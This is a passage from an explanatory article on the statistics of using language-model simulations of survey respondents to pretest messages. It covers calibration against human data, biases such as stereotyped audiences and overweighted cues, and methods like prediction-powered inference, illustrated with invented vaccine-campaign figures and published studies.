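Chance variation between a model's answers has little effect on a simple comparison, because high and low answers cancel out when the agency averages over hundreds of profiles. It becomes a problem in calibration, which uses human results to correct the model's predictions. In the simplest form of calibration, the agency takes cases with both simulated and human results and fits a straight line that predicts the human result from the simulated one. If each simulated result comes from a single random answer, some of the differences between them are due to chance,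 which makes the fitted line too flat and the corrected effects too small.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* proves that, with a straight-line correction and a few simplifying assumptions, the estimated effect shrinks to a fraction R of the real one, where

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

Here V is the variance of the model's underlying average answers across cases with the same background characteristics, σ² is the variance of single answers around those averages, and K is the number of answers the agency averages for each case. Suppose the model's underlying click-rate predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and single answers vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one answer per headline, R is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31, so a real difference of 0.10 points would come out as 0.03. R rises to 0.69 with five answers and 0.82 with ten.

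The researchers checked this on artificial data with a true effect of 0.30 and deliberately heavy noise. The corrected estimate was about 0.02 with one answer per case and 0.28 with 200. Far fewer answers are enough with real models. On the Upworthy headlines, most of the improvement came from the first few answers, and the researchers recommend averaging five to ten.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove the noise with less computation, but the model would then always give its most probable answer, which can also erase real differences between messages. In the example of the message that raises agreement from 30% to 40%, the model would answer "disagree" with or without the message.

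The researchers suggest that noise also explains why the uncorrected predictions for question headlines were too small. Their proof doesn't support this, because it concerns the fitted line. Noise that averages out to zero doesn't change the expected difference between two raw averages, however few answers the agency collects. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini lacked information about how much Upworthy's readers disliked questions, which Claude Opus 5.5 also underestimated in Jung and An's tests. The prompt may also have contributed, because it gave a click rate of 0.80% as a sample answer. If the model's predictions stayed close to that figure, they would have differed too little between headlines. Nobody has tested either explanation.

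### What the wrong size costs

Getting the size wrong is most expensive when the agency uses a simulated effect to plan an experiment on people. For a standardised effect d, the rule of thumb for sample size becomes

n ≈ 16/d²

people per group for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the simulation predicts an effect of 0.2, the rule asks for 400 people per group. If the real effect is 0.1, the experiment needs 1,600. With only 400, its real power is about 29%.

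At $2.50 per participant, testing one message against a control group would cost $2,000 with the smaller sample and $8,000 with the larger one. But the smaller test would fail to detect a message that works seven times out of ten, and the agency might then drop that message.

The other three times, the human experiment finds a significant effect but overestimates it, which is known as the winner's curse. With 400 people per group, a measured effect must be at least 0.14 to be significant, and the significant estimates average about 0.18. To the agency, the experiment would appear to confirm the simulated 0.2, but both figures would be about twice the true effect.

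Even a smaller exaggeration makes an experiment much less likely to detect the real effect. If the simulated effect is 1.43 times the real one, the average in Cui's 2024 version, an experiment planned for 80% power to detect the simulated effect has about 51% power to detect the real one.

The agency can avoid much of this without knowing which cause is responsible. A pilot survey of 50 people would usually estimate the spread of human answers to within about 20%, so the agency doesn't need to take it from the simulation. The pilot could not measure the effect itself, because even with 50 people in each of two groups, the standard error of a standardised effect is 0.2, twice the real effect in this example. For the effect size, the agency can use the smallest improvement that would justify choosing one message over another, whatever the simulation predicts.

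## Stereotyped audiences and overweighted cues

A pilot survey can correct the spread of a simulation's answers, but it can't show whether the simulated people reacted for the reasons real people would. In the agency's invented results, the pharmacist's text came first only because it moved the 58-year-old Republican by 10 points. The model had six facts about him and the pharmacist's signature on the message. Each of these is a cue, a feature of a profile or message that suggests how the person will react. A model that gives one cue too much weight can favour the wrong message even if its average answers look normal.

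### From a few facts to a whole person

As Gui and Toubia found with prices, a model fills in what the prompt leaves out with whatever usually accompanies the stated facts. When a profile is short, the model has to draw those details from training text, which isn't a representative sample of real life. A Republican who refuses a vaccine may end up in a news story, while one who gets a booster will not. The word "Republican" may therefore predict vaccine refusal better in the training text than in the population.

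A simulation can exaggerate the difference between groups, or it can get each group's average right but make the people within the group too alike. The invented figures below show willingness to get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 100, in an audience that is half Democrats and half Republicans.

| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Standard deviation within each party | Variation explained by party |
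|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65 | 50 | 25 | 8% |
| Simulation, people too alike | 65 | 50 | 5 | 69% |
| Simulation, parties too far apart | 80 | 35 | 25 | 45% |

The last column shows explained variance, the share of the differences between people that party accounts for. The whole audience's average is 57.5 in every row, so comparing it with a survey average would reveal neither error. Making people too alike does limited harm in a pretest as long as the party averages are right, but if the model places the parties too far apart, the agency could give up on persuading Republicans.

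Early simulations often misjudged how much such traits matter. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, by Bisbee and colleagues, used demographic traits to predict how GPT-3.5 respondents and real respondents rated social groups. The simulated ratings varied too little, and 48% of the estimated weights on the traits differed significantly from those for real respondents. If the simulation were accurate, only about 5% would differ by chance.

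### Who believes and shares misinformation

Choi, Young and Ferrara's *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) gives more detailed evidence on which cues models overuse. They reran three online surveys in which people had rated whether they believed false claims and whether they would share them. The participants were 486 Americans asked about public health in 2023, 377 Americans asked about climate change in 2025, and 708 South Koreans asked about pandemic politics in 2020.

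Each simulated respondent received one real participant's profile, which covered demographics such as age and education. It also covered attitudes and habits, including political leaning, trust in science, health literacy and social media use, though the list differed between surveys. The rest of the profile described the participant's personal network, including the people they discussed things with, what those people were like and which of them knew each other. The simulated respondent then rated a claim, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", from 1 to 7 and, in a separate prompt, reported how willing the person would be to share it.

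The team used large and small models from several countries, open and proprietary, including some that reason at length before answering. The simulated answers roughly matched the human distributions and, in most set-ups, correlated moderately with the real participants' answers. No model or prompt format was consistently best.

The simulated respondents shared what they believed far more consistently than people do. Among human participants, the rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. In the simulations, it was 0.90–0.93 for health, 0.95–0.96 for climate and 0.74–0.77 for politics. People also share claims for humor or to show whose side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A publisher who asked a simulated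 audience whether it believed a headline and whether it would share it would get nearly the same answer to both questions.

The profiles also predicted simulated answers much better than human ones. Choi and colleagues fitted regressions to predict belief and sharing from everything in the profile, then measured how much variance the regressions explained among respondents left out of the fitting. The ranges below cover three versions of the prompt.

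| Survey | Outcome | Explained variance, people | Explained variance, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Belief | 6.9% | 68.7–83.1% |
| Public health | Sharing | 19.1% | 80.8–87.4% |
| Climate change | Belief | 10.2% | 72.2–75.9% |
| Climate change | Sharing | 20.5% | 73.4–75.2% |
| Pandemic politics | Belief | 22.8% | 73.6–75.1% |
| Pandemic politics | Sharing | 4.2% | 58.0–70.3% |

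When guessing how much a person believes the health claims, knowing their profile reduces the typical error by less than 4% for real people, but by 59% for people simulated with the original prompt.

The design of the study probably accounts for part of this gap. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models for each profile, which removes much of the random variation, whereas each human answer came from one person on one occasion. If a profile explains a share R² of the variation in single answers, it explains

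mR² / (1 + (m − 1)R²)

of the variation in the average of m answers whose random parts are independent. Even if each model were as erratic as a person, averaging about 10 of them would raise the figure for belief in the political claims from 22.8% to about 74%. The same explanation would need about 66 models for belief in the health claims, so averaging is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The prompt also told the models to answer "based ONLY on the profile", which invites answers that follow closely from it.

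The models used some parts of the profile and neglected others. Choi and colleagues measured how much each part mattered by refitting each regression without it and recording the loss of predictive power. If the full regression explains 20% of the variation and the reduced one explains 15%, the missing part accounted for a quarter of the explained variation. For the human answers, the personal network and the attitudes and habits each accounted for a substantial share. For the simulated answers, attitudes and habits dominated, and removing the network reduced predictive power little or not at all. The weights for trust in science, political leaning and social media use differed most between the simulated and human answers.

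To look for a cause, the team examined 42,583 passages of reasoning that the models wrote before answering. These mentioned political leaning and trust in science most often and personal networks much less. The team also used OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, to search a public body of training text. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy came up repeatedly in 187 passages that linked misinformation to something in the profiles, and these passages tended to describe each factor as making people either more or less susceptible.

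This supports the idea that models lean on whatever researchers and journalists write about most, but Choi and colleagues rightly call it exploratory. The developers of the major proprietary models don't publish their training data, so the passages may differ from the text those models were trained on. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The models could be neglecting networks simply because trust in science is a single rating, while a network is a set of people and relationships that the model has to combine first.

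The study compared people rather than messages, so it doesn't measure errors in treatment effects. Giving too much weight to trust in science can distort a pretest when a message appeals to that trust, because the extra weight affects one condition more than the other. A text that works by getting families to talk could instead look weaker in the simulation than it is.

### Doctors, brands and other trusted names

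Messages often name a trusted source, such as a doctor or a health agency, to be more credible. It is hard to find published experiments that vary a message's source and compare simulated reactions with human ones. The claim that models give trusted sources too much weight is therefore an inference from evidence on related cues.

Some of that evidence concerns the influence of other people's views. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models to replicate an established study of how people in social networks change their beliefs. Overall, the models shifted towards the views around them more than people did. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Rieger and Roesler, whose simulated participants moved their estimates towards advice far more readily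 than people did and rarely kept their first answer. A text that told readers how many of their neighbours had already had the vaccine might therefore do better in a simulation than with real people.

Simulated audiences may also give too much weight to familiar names. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found that simulated consumers relied on broad cultural cues and inflated the figures for well-known brands. The simulated estimates of brand awareness, use and demand were off by an average of 19.8 points. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulated ones look bad.

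None of these cues is quite the same as an endorsement. The model could also easily underestimate how much a local pharmacist's signature matters to patients. They may have known the pharmacist for ten years, while the model has only a first name and a job title.

Suppose the agency compares two new drafts. One reads, "Dr Ruiz, a family doctor in your county, recommends this year's COVID-19 vaccine." The other reads, "This year's COVID-19 vaccine is free and takes ten minutes. Walk in any day before 7 pm." Half the audience trusts doctors a great deal and half does not. The invented figures show the effect of each draft in points.

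| | High trust in doctors | Low trust in doctors | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's draft, people | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Practical draft, people | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Doctor's draft, simulation | +9 | −1 | +4 |
| Practical draft, simulation | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The doctor's draft scores a point higher than the practical draft in the simulation, but a point lower with people. Most people who trust doctors have already heard that doctors recommend the vaccine, so another reminder has little effect on them. The model rates the draft highly because the profile mentions trust in doctors and the message mentions a doctor. Its rating of the practical draft, which doesn't match anything in the profile, is only slightly wrong.

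The agency can reduce the risk by putting Dr Ruiz's name on both drafts. The extra weight on the name then affects both and mostly cancels out, so the simulation compares the rest of the wording. The agency can also remove trust in doctors from the profiles and run the original drafts again. If the doctor's draft loses its lead, the lead depended on that one line of the profile. Neither check shows whether the name is worth using. To find that out, the agency would need to test the draft on two groups of people, one reading it with the name and the other without.

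### Groups pushed apart and pulled together

An agency that wants to send different texts to different groups has a strong reason to use a simulation, because testing for differences between groups is expensive. Detecting a difference in a message's effect between two halves of an audience takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each half contains only half of the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. On the agency's scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes 40,000 people in each condition, or $100,000 per message at $2.50 per person. A simulated audience gives a breakdown by age, party and income for almost nothing.

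That breakdown may be worse than having none. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics ranging from health and crime to values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. If a group's real figure is 6 points from the average, using the average gives an error of 6 points, so a model's estimate for that group is only useful if its error is smaller.

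The models in Ratto's study did worst on people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and on racial and ethnic minorities. These may be the people a vaccination campaign is trying hardest to reach. The models made groups too similar on some topics and too different on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. For some questions about access to services and other personal experiences, they erased differences that the surveys had found. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so an agency couldn't fix the problem by shrinking every simulated difference by the same amount.

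In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

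Verasight's simulated respondents differed too little by party. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments, the last of which used the company's most elaborate system, THESEUS. It starts with 1,000 records from a US Census Bureau survey, which supply each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews then estimate the person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses the profile to assign a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions. Verasight calls the results digital twins, although none reproduces a particular person's opinions.

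THESEUS missed the real survey percentages by an average of 6.6 points for the whole population, but by 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. Its simulated Democrats were too conservative and its simulated Republicans too liberal, so the two errors partly cancelled in the national figure. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

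Differences in method could produce both patterns. Always giving the most likely answer can inflate the gap between groups as well as treatment effects. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer yes, the model would report 100% and 0%. If the real figures were 60% and 80%, it would report 100% for both, which could make some answers look universal, as Pew found.

THESEUS avoids that habit by prompting for probabilities, but its profiles may contain contradictions. Separate statistical models estimate a person's party, ideology and past vote from demographic and geographic details. If these traits are drawn independently, some simulated Democrats will be conservatives who voted for Donald Trump. Suppose 90% of real Democrats and 10% of real Republicans favour a policy, and GPT-5.4 predicts these rates correctly for consistent profiles. If 40% of the profiles in each party are so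 contradictory that GPT-5.4 gives a 50% chance of support, the simulated figures will be 74% and 26%. Each figure is off by 16 points, but the average of the two is correct.

This explanation is an inference, but it fits a result that Morris and colleagues found paradoxical. THESEUS did not pull Black voters, young people or college graduates towards an even split, although these groups also lean strongly one way. Their race, age and education came directly from the census records, but their party was estimated. Verasight checked the estimated traits by comparing their national totals with real polls, and found an average error of 3.6 points. This check would not have revealed contradictions, because totals can be accurate even when the traits don't fit together within each person.

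The company's first experiment also suggests that the direction of the error depends on the method. The company gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and asked it to predict each person's answers. On a question about housing rules, the model overestimated support for both positions, put the wrong one ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Errors in small subgroups reached 30 points, and errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged about 15. The model, the profiles and the questions all changed between this experiment and THESEUS, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking for probabilities.

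All of these studies concern people's existing opinions, and errors in simulating those opinions can cancel when the agency subtracts the control average. This may be why the *Nature* team predicted treatment effects somewhat better for Republican samples, while Pew found especially large errors in Republicans' simulated opinions. The two sets of results are more consistent on race, since the *Nature* team's predictions were also better for white samples and Pew's twins were especially inaccurate for Black adults.

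A model that predicts effects accurately within each group may still be unable to tell which group a message will move more. Suppose one text raises willingness by 2 points among Democrats and 1 point among Republicans, while another raises it by 6 and 7. A model that predicts 1 and 2 for the first text and 7 and 6 for the second ranks the texts correctly within each party but is wrong both times about which party responds more. Yeykelis and colleagues' simulations reproduced only 6 of 22 such interactions, so the agency should not choose a different text for each group based on a simulation alone.

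### Starting from people's real opinions

Longer profiles don't reliably fix stereotyping. In its second experiment, Verasight added voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs to the profiles and switched to the newer GPT-5. Some predictions improved and others got worse. Toubia (2025) concludes that digital twins capture some relative differences between people, but not yet the unique judgments of a specific person. Whether a profile includes the person's current opinion of the subject may matter more than its length.

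Pohl and colleagues tested this with 391 people in Britain, who used a five-point scale to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments, rated their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models simulated every participant. Each prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and real starting view, along with the comments they had read.

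When given people's real starting views, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards one side. This is a lenient test because errors in opposite directions cancel. The team found such errors when it looked at individual topics and sets of comments. The average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Much of this accuracy probably came from the starting view, since people often didn't change their minds.

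When the six models had to guess a person's initial opinion from the rest of the profile, they produced too few strong opinions. They then simulated the effect of the comments starting from those guesses, and all six models' final answers differed significantly from the human ones.

Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference to accuracy. Pohl and colleagues removed both from the prompts for three of the models but kept the starting view and familiarity with the topic. The average gap between human and simulated final views grew slightly for two models, from 0.055 to 0.073 points and from 0.118 to 0.129, and shrank slightly for GPT-5 mini, from 0.011 to 0.005. These details also did little to predict which real people changed their minds, but ethnicity and education predicted changes of view in GPT-5.2's simulations, and agreeableness did so in those of Claude Opus 4.6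 and Qwen3-32B. The team screened many traits with a loose threshold, so a few of these links may be due to chance.

This finding can be reconciled with Choi and colleagues' warning about attitudes, because some attitudes predict responses better than others. A person's rating of universal basic income before reading three comments strongly predicts their rating afterwards, so a model that relies heavily on it will often be right. Trust in science is a much weaker predictor of whether someone believes a particular false claim. For the vaccine texts, the profile should therefore include how likely the person already is to get vaccinated, which matters more than their general trust in institutions.

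Even when given people's real starting views, the models predicted poorly which comments those people would find convincing. The average rank correlation between a model's ranking of the three comments and the matching person's was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. People disagreed so much about which comments were convincing that even a perfect forecast of the average ranking would have scored low. But the models kept ranking the same comments highly, whatever profile they were given. An agency that saw hundreds of simulated people agree on the best draft could easily mistake this for a strong preference in the audience.

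The models also changed their answers more often than people did, usually by a smaller amount, and most overused the neutral option. Some also reacted to the wording of the question. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. When Gemini 3 Flash rated the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, the comments lowered its support by 0.54 points on average, but with the opposite statement, its support fell by only 0.05. Real participants' support fell by similar amounts under the two wordings, 0.43 and 0.36.

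The agency could collect starting views cheaply by asking 400 people how likely they are to get vaccinated and building one profile from each person. The survey wouldn't need to show them any messages, and it would cost $1,000 at $2.50 per person.

If the model drifts towards neutral, the agency needs the simulated control group to measure a message's effect correctly. Subtracting each person's real starting answer from the simulated answer after the message would count the drift as part of the effect. Suppose the model moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 50, whatever the message. Someone who starts at 90 would drop to 86, and a text with no effect would appear to have lowered that person's answer by 4 points. The simulated control answer would also drop to 86, so subtracting it instead would give the correct effect of zero.

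## Correcting simulated results with human data

Subtracting the control average does not remove errors that depend on the message, such as overestimating the effect of a pharmacist's signature. Researchers can find those errors only by using human answers, which they do in two very different ways.

### Why a good match is not enough

Researchers more often check a model against people in one setting and then trust its unadjusted answers in another, an approach Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". For example, one team found that language models reproduced people's main responses in trust games, and argued that the models could help researchers study human trust more broadly. The alternative, "statistical calibration", combines simulated and human answers, using the human ones to measure and remove the model's error.

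As Li and Ji found with climate messages, a good match doesn't guarantee a correct treatment effect. Even small errors matter if they differ between messages. Suppose the simulated averages are within 1 point of the human averages for every message, an outstanding match. If the model is 1 point too high for the pharmacist's text and 1 point too low for the infection-rate text, its estimate of the gap between them is off by 2 points, which may be more than the real gap. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis that treated its labels as human ones had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

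To justify using simulated answers without adjustment, the agency would need to show that its messages were not in the model's training data and that the model's errors do not change any average the analysis depends on. Using new, unpublished messages would meet the first requirement. But the agency could check the second only by collecting the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

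Calibration needs human answers too, which can come from past experiments or new tests. An organisation with a record of past experiments can use it to learn how to predict human answers from simulated ones, then apply that method to messages nobody has read yet. An organisation without such a record can show the new messages to a modest number of people and use simulated answers to make the results more precise.

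### Learning a correction from past experiments

If the agency has kept the data from its earlier message tests, it can simulate each participant reading the message they saw, then fit a correction to the pairs of simulated and human answers.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by three researchers at Spotify, works out when this procedure gives the right treatment effect. Let Y be a person's real answer, Y* the simulated answer and X the person's known characteristics, such as age. The calibration function is

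μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

where E means the average. In words, it is the average real answer of people with characteristics x to whom the model gave the answer y*. If the model gave a group of 58-year-olds a 70 and they really averaged 55, then μ(58, 70) is 55. The agency estimates this function from its past experiments, simulates the new message and a control condition, replaces each simulated answer with its corrected value, and compares the averages:

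effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 0]

Here W is 1 for the message and 0 for the control condition, and P is 1 for the new simulation and 0 for the past experiments on people.

If the fitted correction is 20 plus half the simulated answer, simulated averages of 78 for the pharmacist's text and 70 for the control become 59 and 55, and the estimated effect falls from 8 points to 4. The corrected result can therefore be accurate even when the model's answers are far too high or its effects are twice the true size. In one of the Spotify team's tests on artificial data, the raw simulated effect averaged about 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, and the correction recovered the true effect almost exactly.

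The formula gives the right answer only under two conditions. One is surrogacy, a term from medical trials, where researchers sometimes use a cheap measure such as a blood test as a surrogate for an outcome such as survival. In symbols, it is

Y ⟂ W | X, Y*

where ⟂ means "is independent of". Once the agency knows a person's characteristics and simulated answer, knowing which message the person read must not help to predict the real answer. Surrogacy fails if a message works in a way that the model misses. If patients trust Dana because she has served them for years, then among people to whom the model gives a 70, those who read Dana's text will really be more willing than those who did not.

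The other condition is comparability:

Y ⟂ P | X, Y*

A simulated answer of 70 must correspond to the same average human answer in the new setting as it did in the past experiments. The new simulated answers must also fall within the range of the old ones. If every past simulated answer fell between 40 and 80, the agency has no evidence of what average human answer a simulated 95 would correspond to.

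Random variation in single answers makes a fitted line too flat and can also break surrogacy. Suppose the model's average answer for the 58-year-old is 50 after the pharmacist's text and 45 without it. A single answer of 48 could easily come from either condition, so knowing the condition would still help predict what he would really say. Averaging several answers reduces both problems.

### A trial on Upworthy headlines

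The Spotify team tried the method on their 417 Upworthy tests of question headlines. For each headline, they averaged ten predictions from GPT-4o-mini. Their corrections also used the headline's length, the number of headlines in the test and the week it ran. They divided the tests into five groups and corrected each group with a function learned from the other four, so no test influenced its own correction.

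| Method | Effect of asking a question, in percentage points | Share of human effect | Distance from human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Straight-line correction | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The last two methods predict with decision trees. A tree divides the headlines into small groups, such as short headlines with a predicted click rate above 0.9%, and predicts the average real click rate of each group. Unlike a regression line, this correction can follow a curve. Because the remaining gap is less than two standard errors, the team concludes that these methods close it.

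That reading is generous, because the result still leaves out about a third of the effect. The random forest's gap is 0.037 points with a standard error of about 0.03, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 0.10 points, which would be most of the effect. The estimates also depend on how many predictions are averaged. With about five per headline, the gradient-boosted trees estimated the effect at −0.10 points, closer to the human result than their estimate with ten.

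Some of the improvement may not come from the language model. An editor who turns a headline into a question often also changes its length, and the correction can learn the effect of length from real clicks. Fitting the same trees without GPT-4o-mini's predictions would show how much the predictions add.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a blog post about the research, describes the headlines as a nearly ideal case because the outcome is a simple click, the versions differ only in their text, and models' training data covers a great deal about what makes a headline engaging. The team also found little sign that GPT-4o-mini had memorised the archive. When they gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, none of its completions came close to the original. Harder tests would include a change to a page's layout or to a price, or a text message meant to get somebody to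 a pharmacy three weeks later.

### Testing a correction on old data

An organisation can check a correction before relying on it by fitting the function on some of its past experiments and applying it to others. If surrogacy holds, the corrected predictions should match the human average under each message w:

E[Y | W = w] = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = w]

Suppose the correction predicts an average of 61 for readers of an old reminder, but the 400 people who read it averaged 66. With a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 1.25, so the prediction is off by 4 standard errors and the agency should reject the correction. The researchers call this a falsification test because it can count against the correction but cannot prove it right.

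For the Upworthy headlines, the team fitted each correction on the earliest 333 question tests and checked it on the latest 84. The straight-line correction failed because it missed the average click rate by 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. The random forest missed by 0.08 points (1.6 standard errors) and the gradient-boosted trees by 0.07 (1.4), so both passed.

With this little data, an inaccurate correction can pass the test. The standard error is about 0.05 points, so the test would miss an error of 0.10 points about half of the time, and an error that size is nearly as large as the effect the team wanted to measure. A failure can also be misleading, because the test compares average click rates, whereas a publisher cares about the difference between two headlines. If Upworthy's readers clicked less in the later months, a correction could get every click rate wrong and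 still predict the differences between headlines correctly.

The researchers also derived a limit on how wrong the effect can be when the new data look different from the old. If no outcome is larger than B in absolute size, the error from this mismatch is at most

2B × (TV₀ + TV₁)

where TV₀ and TV₁ are the total variation distances between the old and new data in the control and message conditions. The early and late Upworthy data turned out to differ greatly, with distances of 0.83 and 0.82. With B equal to 1, the limit is 3.30. Two click rates can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 3.30 rules nothing out. The actual error that the team reports was tiny, at most 0.013 percentage points, partly because the overall drop or rise in clicks affected both kinds of headline alike.

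*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a cruder check, in which researchers abandon the simulation or improve the model if its estimated bias is at least as large as the smallest effect that matters. An agency that cares about differences of 1 point would fail this check if past simulated effects were off by 2 points. The check is stricter than necessary for choosing between drafts, because a bias that inflates every draft's effect by the same 2 points does not change their ranking.

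### New kinds of message

All these checks use messages that people have already read. Suppose a publisher has tested only curiosity headlines, which hold back part of the story, and the model always predicts twice as many clicks as they get. The publisher learns to halve the predictions, then considers a plain headline, which states the news outright. The click-through rates below are invented.

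| Headline | Model's prediction | After correction | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, old test | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Curiosity, old test | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Curiosity, new test | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Plain, new test | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The correction passes every check on the old headlines and gets the new curiosity headline exactly right. But the model already predicts clicks on plain headlines accurately, so halving its prediction makes it too low. The publisher picks the curiosity headline, expecting it to win by 0.3 percentage points, and it loses by 0.9. Surrogacy has failed because two headlines with the same prediction would now get different numbers of clicks depending on their style. Comparability has also failed because a prediction of 2.4% no longer corresponds to the same click rate as it did for the old headlines.

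Testing one plain headline on real readers would have warned the publisher, but a thousand more tests of curiosity headlines would not, because they contain no information about plain ones. As the Spotify researchers point out, this makes a learned correction least trustworthy where it would be most useful, on messages unlike any the organisation has tried. An agency could reasonably apply a correction from last year's flu reminders to this year's, but it would have much less reason to apply it to the first text about a new disease.

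The choice of model also affects how plausible the conditions are. A general-purpose chatbot has to predict both how an audience behaves and how messages change that behaviour. Training it on a publisher's ordinary traffic mainly improves its predictions of how the audience behaves, because the data don't show what would have happened with a different headline. Training it on past experiments, with each version labelled, can improve its predictions of how messages change behaviour, if the new messages resemble the old ones.

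An agency that can list its possible messages in advance can make the old and new messages comparable by testing a random sample from the list. For example, five senders, eight appeals and five closing lines combine into 200 possible texts. If the agency picks 20 of them at random and tests those on people, the model's average accuracy on the 20 is a fair estimate of its average accuracy on all 200, even if it saw some of them in training. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Horton that used this approach for economic games. The estimate applies only to the texts on the list, and with 20 of them it would have a wide margin of error. But a correction learned from the 20 would avoid the publisher's mistake, because random selection would not systematically leave out any style of message on the list.

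To find out whether predicted effects are a guide to real ones, the agency needs many past tests, each supplying one predicted effect and one real effect. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that surrogacy among the people within each experiment neither implies nor requires that predicted effects track real ones across experiments. Surrogacy could hold within every past test while the conversion from simulated to human answers changed from one test to the next. The agency could then learn nothing about a new message from a large simulated effect.

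Those tests should also use similar messages, because pooling different kinds can inflate the correlation, as with the vaccine texts and crime reports. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is 0 within each of two groups of tests but 0.81 when they are pooled. Schultzberg also had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline in 183 Upworthy pairs described what readers would get. The ratings were highly consistent, but after a correction for noise, differences in clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. This illustrates that a precise simulated measure can be almost useless for choosing a message, although it was not a fair test of the model's ability to predict clicks, because the model was asked to rate clarity.

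Even a good correction eventually stops working, because both models and audiences change. Once the agency sends out messages based on corrected predictions alone, it stops collecting the human results that would reveal this. Schultzberg therefore recommends continuing to run experiments on a random share of the decisions that predictions alone could have settled.

### Adding simulated answers to a human sample

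Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem of new messages by having people read every message in the experiment. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. Broska and colleagues (2025) adapted it to experiments with human and simulated participants, which they call "mixed subjects" designs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops several versions for randomised experiments.

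The agency collects human answers as usual and asks the model to predict the answer of each participant. It then has the model predict answers for a much larger number of other profiles. For each message, the estimate is

average prediction for the large sample + (average human answer − average prediction for the same people)

The part in brackets measures how far the model's answers are from the human answers the agency has. Here are invented figures for two of the drafts.

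| | Pharmacist | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer of 500 people | 62 | 61 |
| Average prediction for those 500 people | 70 | 73 |
| Average prediction for 20,000 other profiles | 71 | 72 |
| Combined estimate | 71 + (62 − 70) = 63 | 72 + (61 − 73) = 60 |

The model's predictions are about 8 points too high for one message and 12 for the other, and on their own they would rank the infection-rate text first. The combined estimate removes both errors and uses the predictions to adjust for chance differences between the randomly assigned groups. The model predicts 70 for the people who read the pharmacist's text and 71 for the larger sample, which suggests that these readers were slightly more reluctant than average, so the method raises their result by a point. The other group appears slightly keener than average, so the method lowers its result by a point.

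The bias disappears because the two averages of predictions both estimate the model's average prediction for the whole population. The formula adds one and subtracts the other, so over many repetitions of the experiment they cancel, whatever the model's errors, and the average of the human answers remains. Van Loon and Kanopka show that their estimates of the treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples, whereas many statistical methods guarantee only that bias fades as the sample grows.

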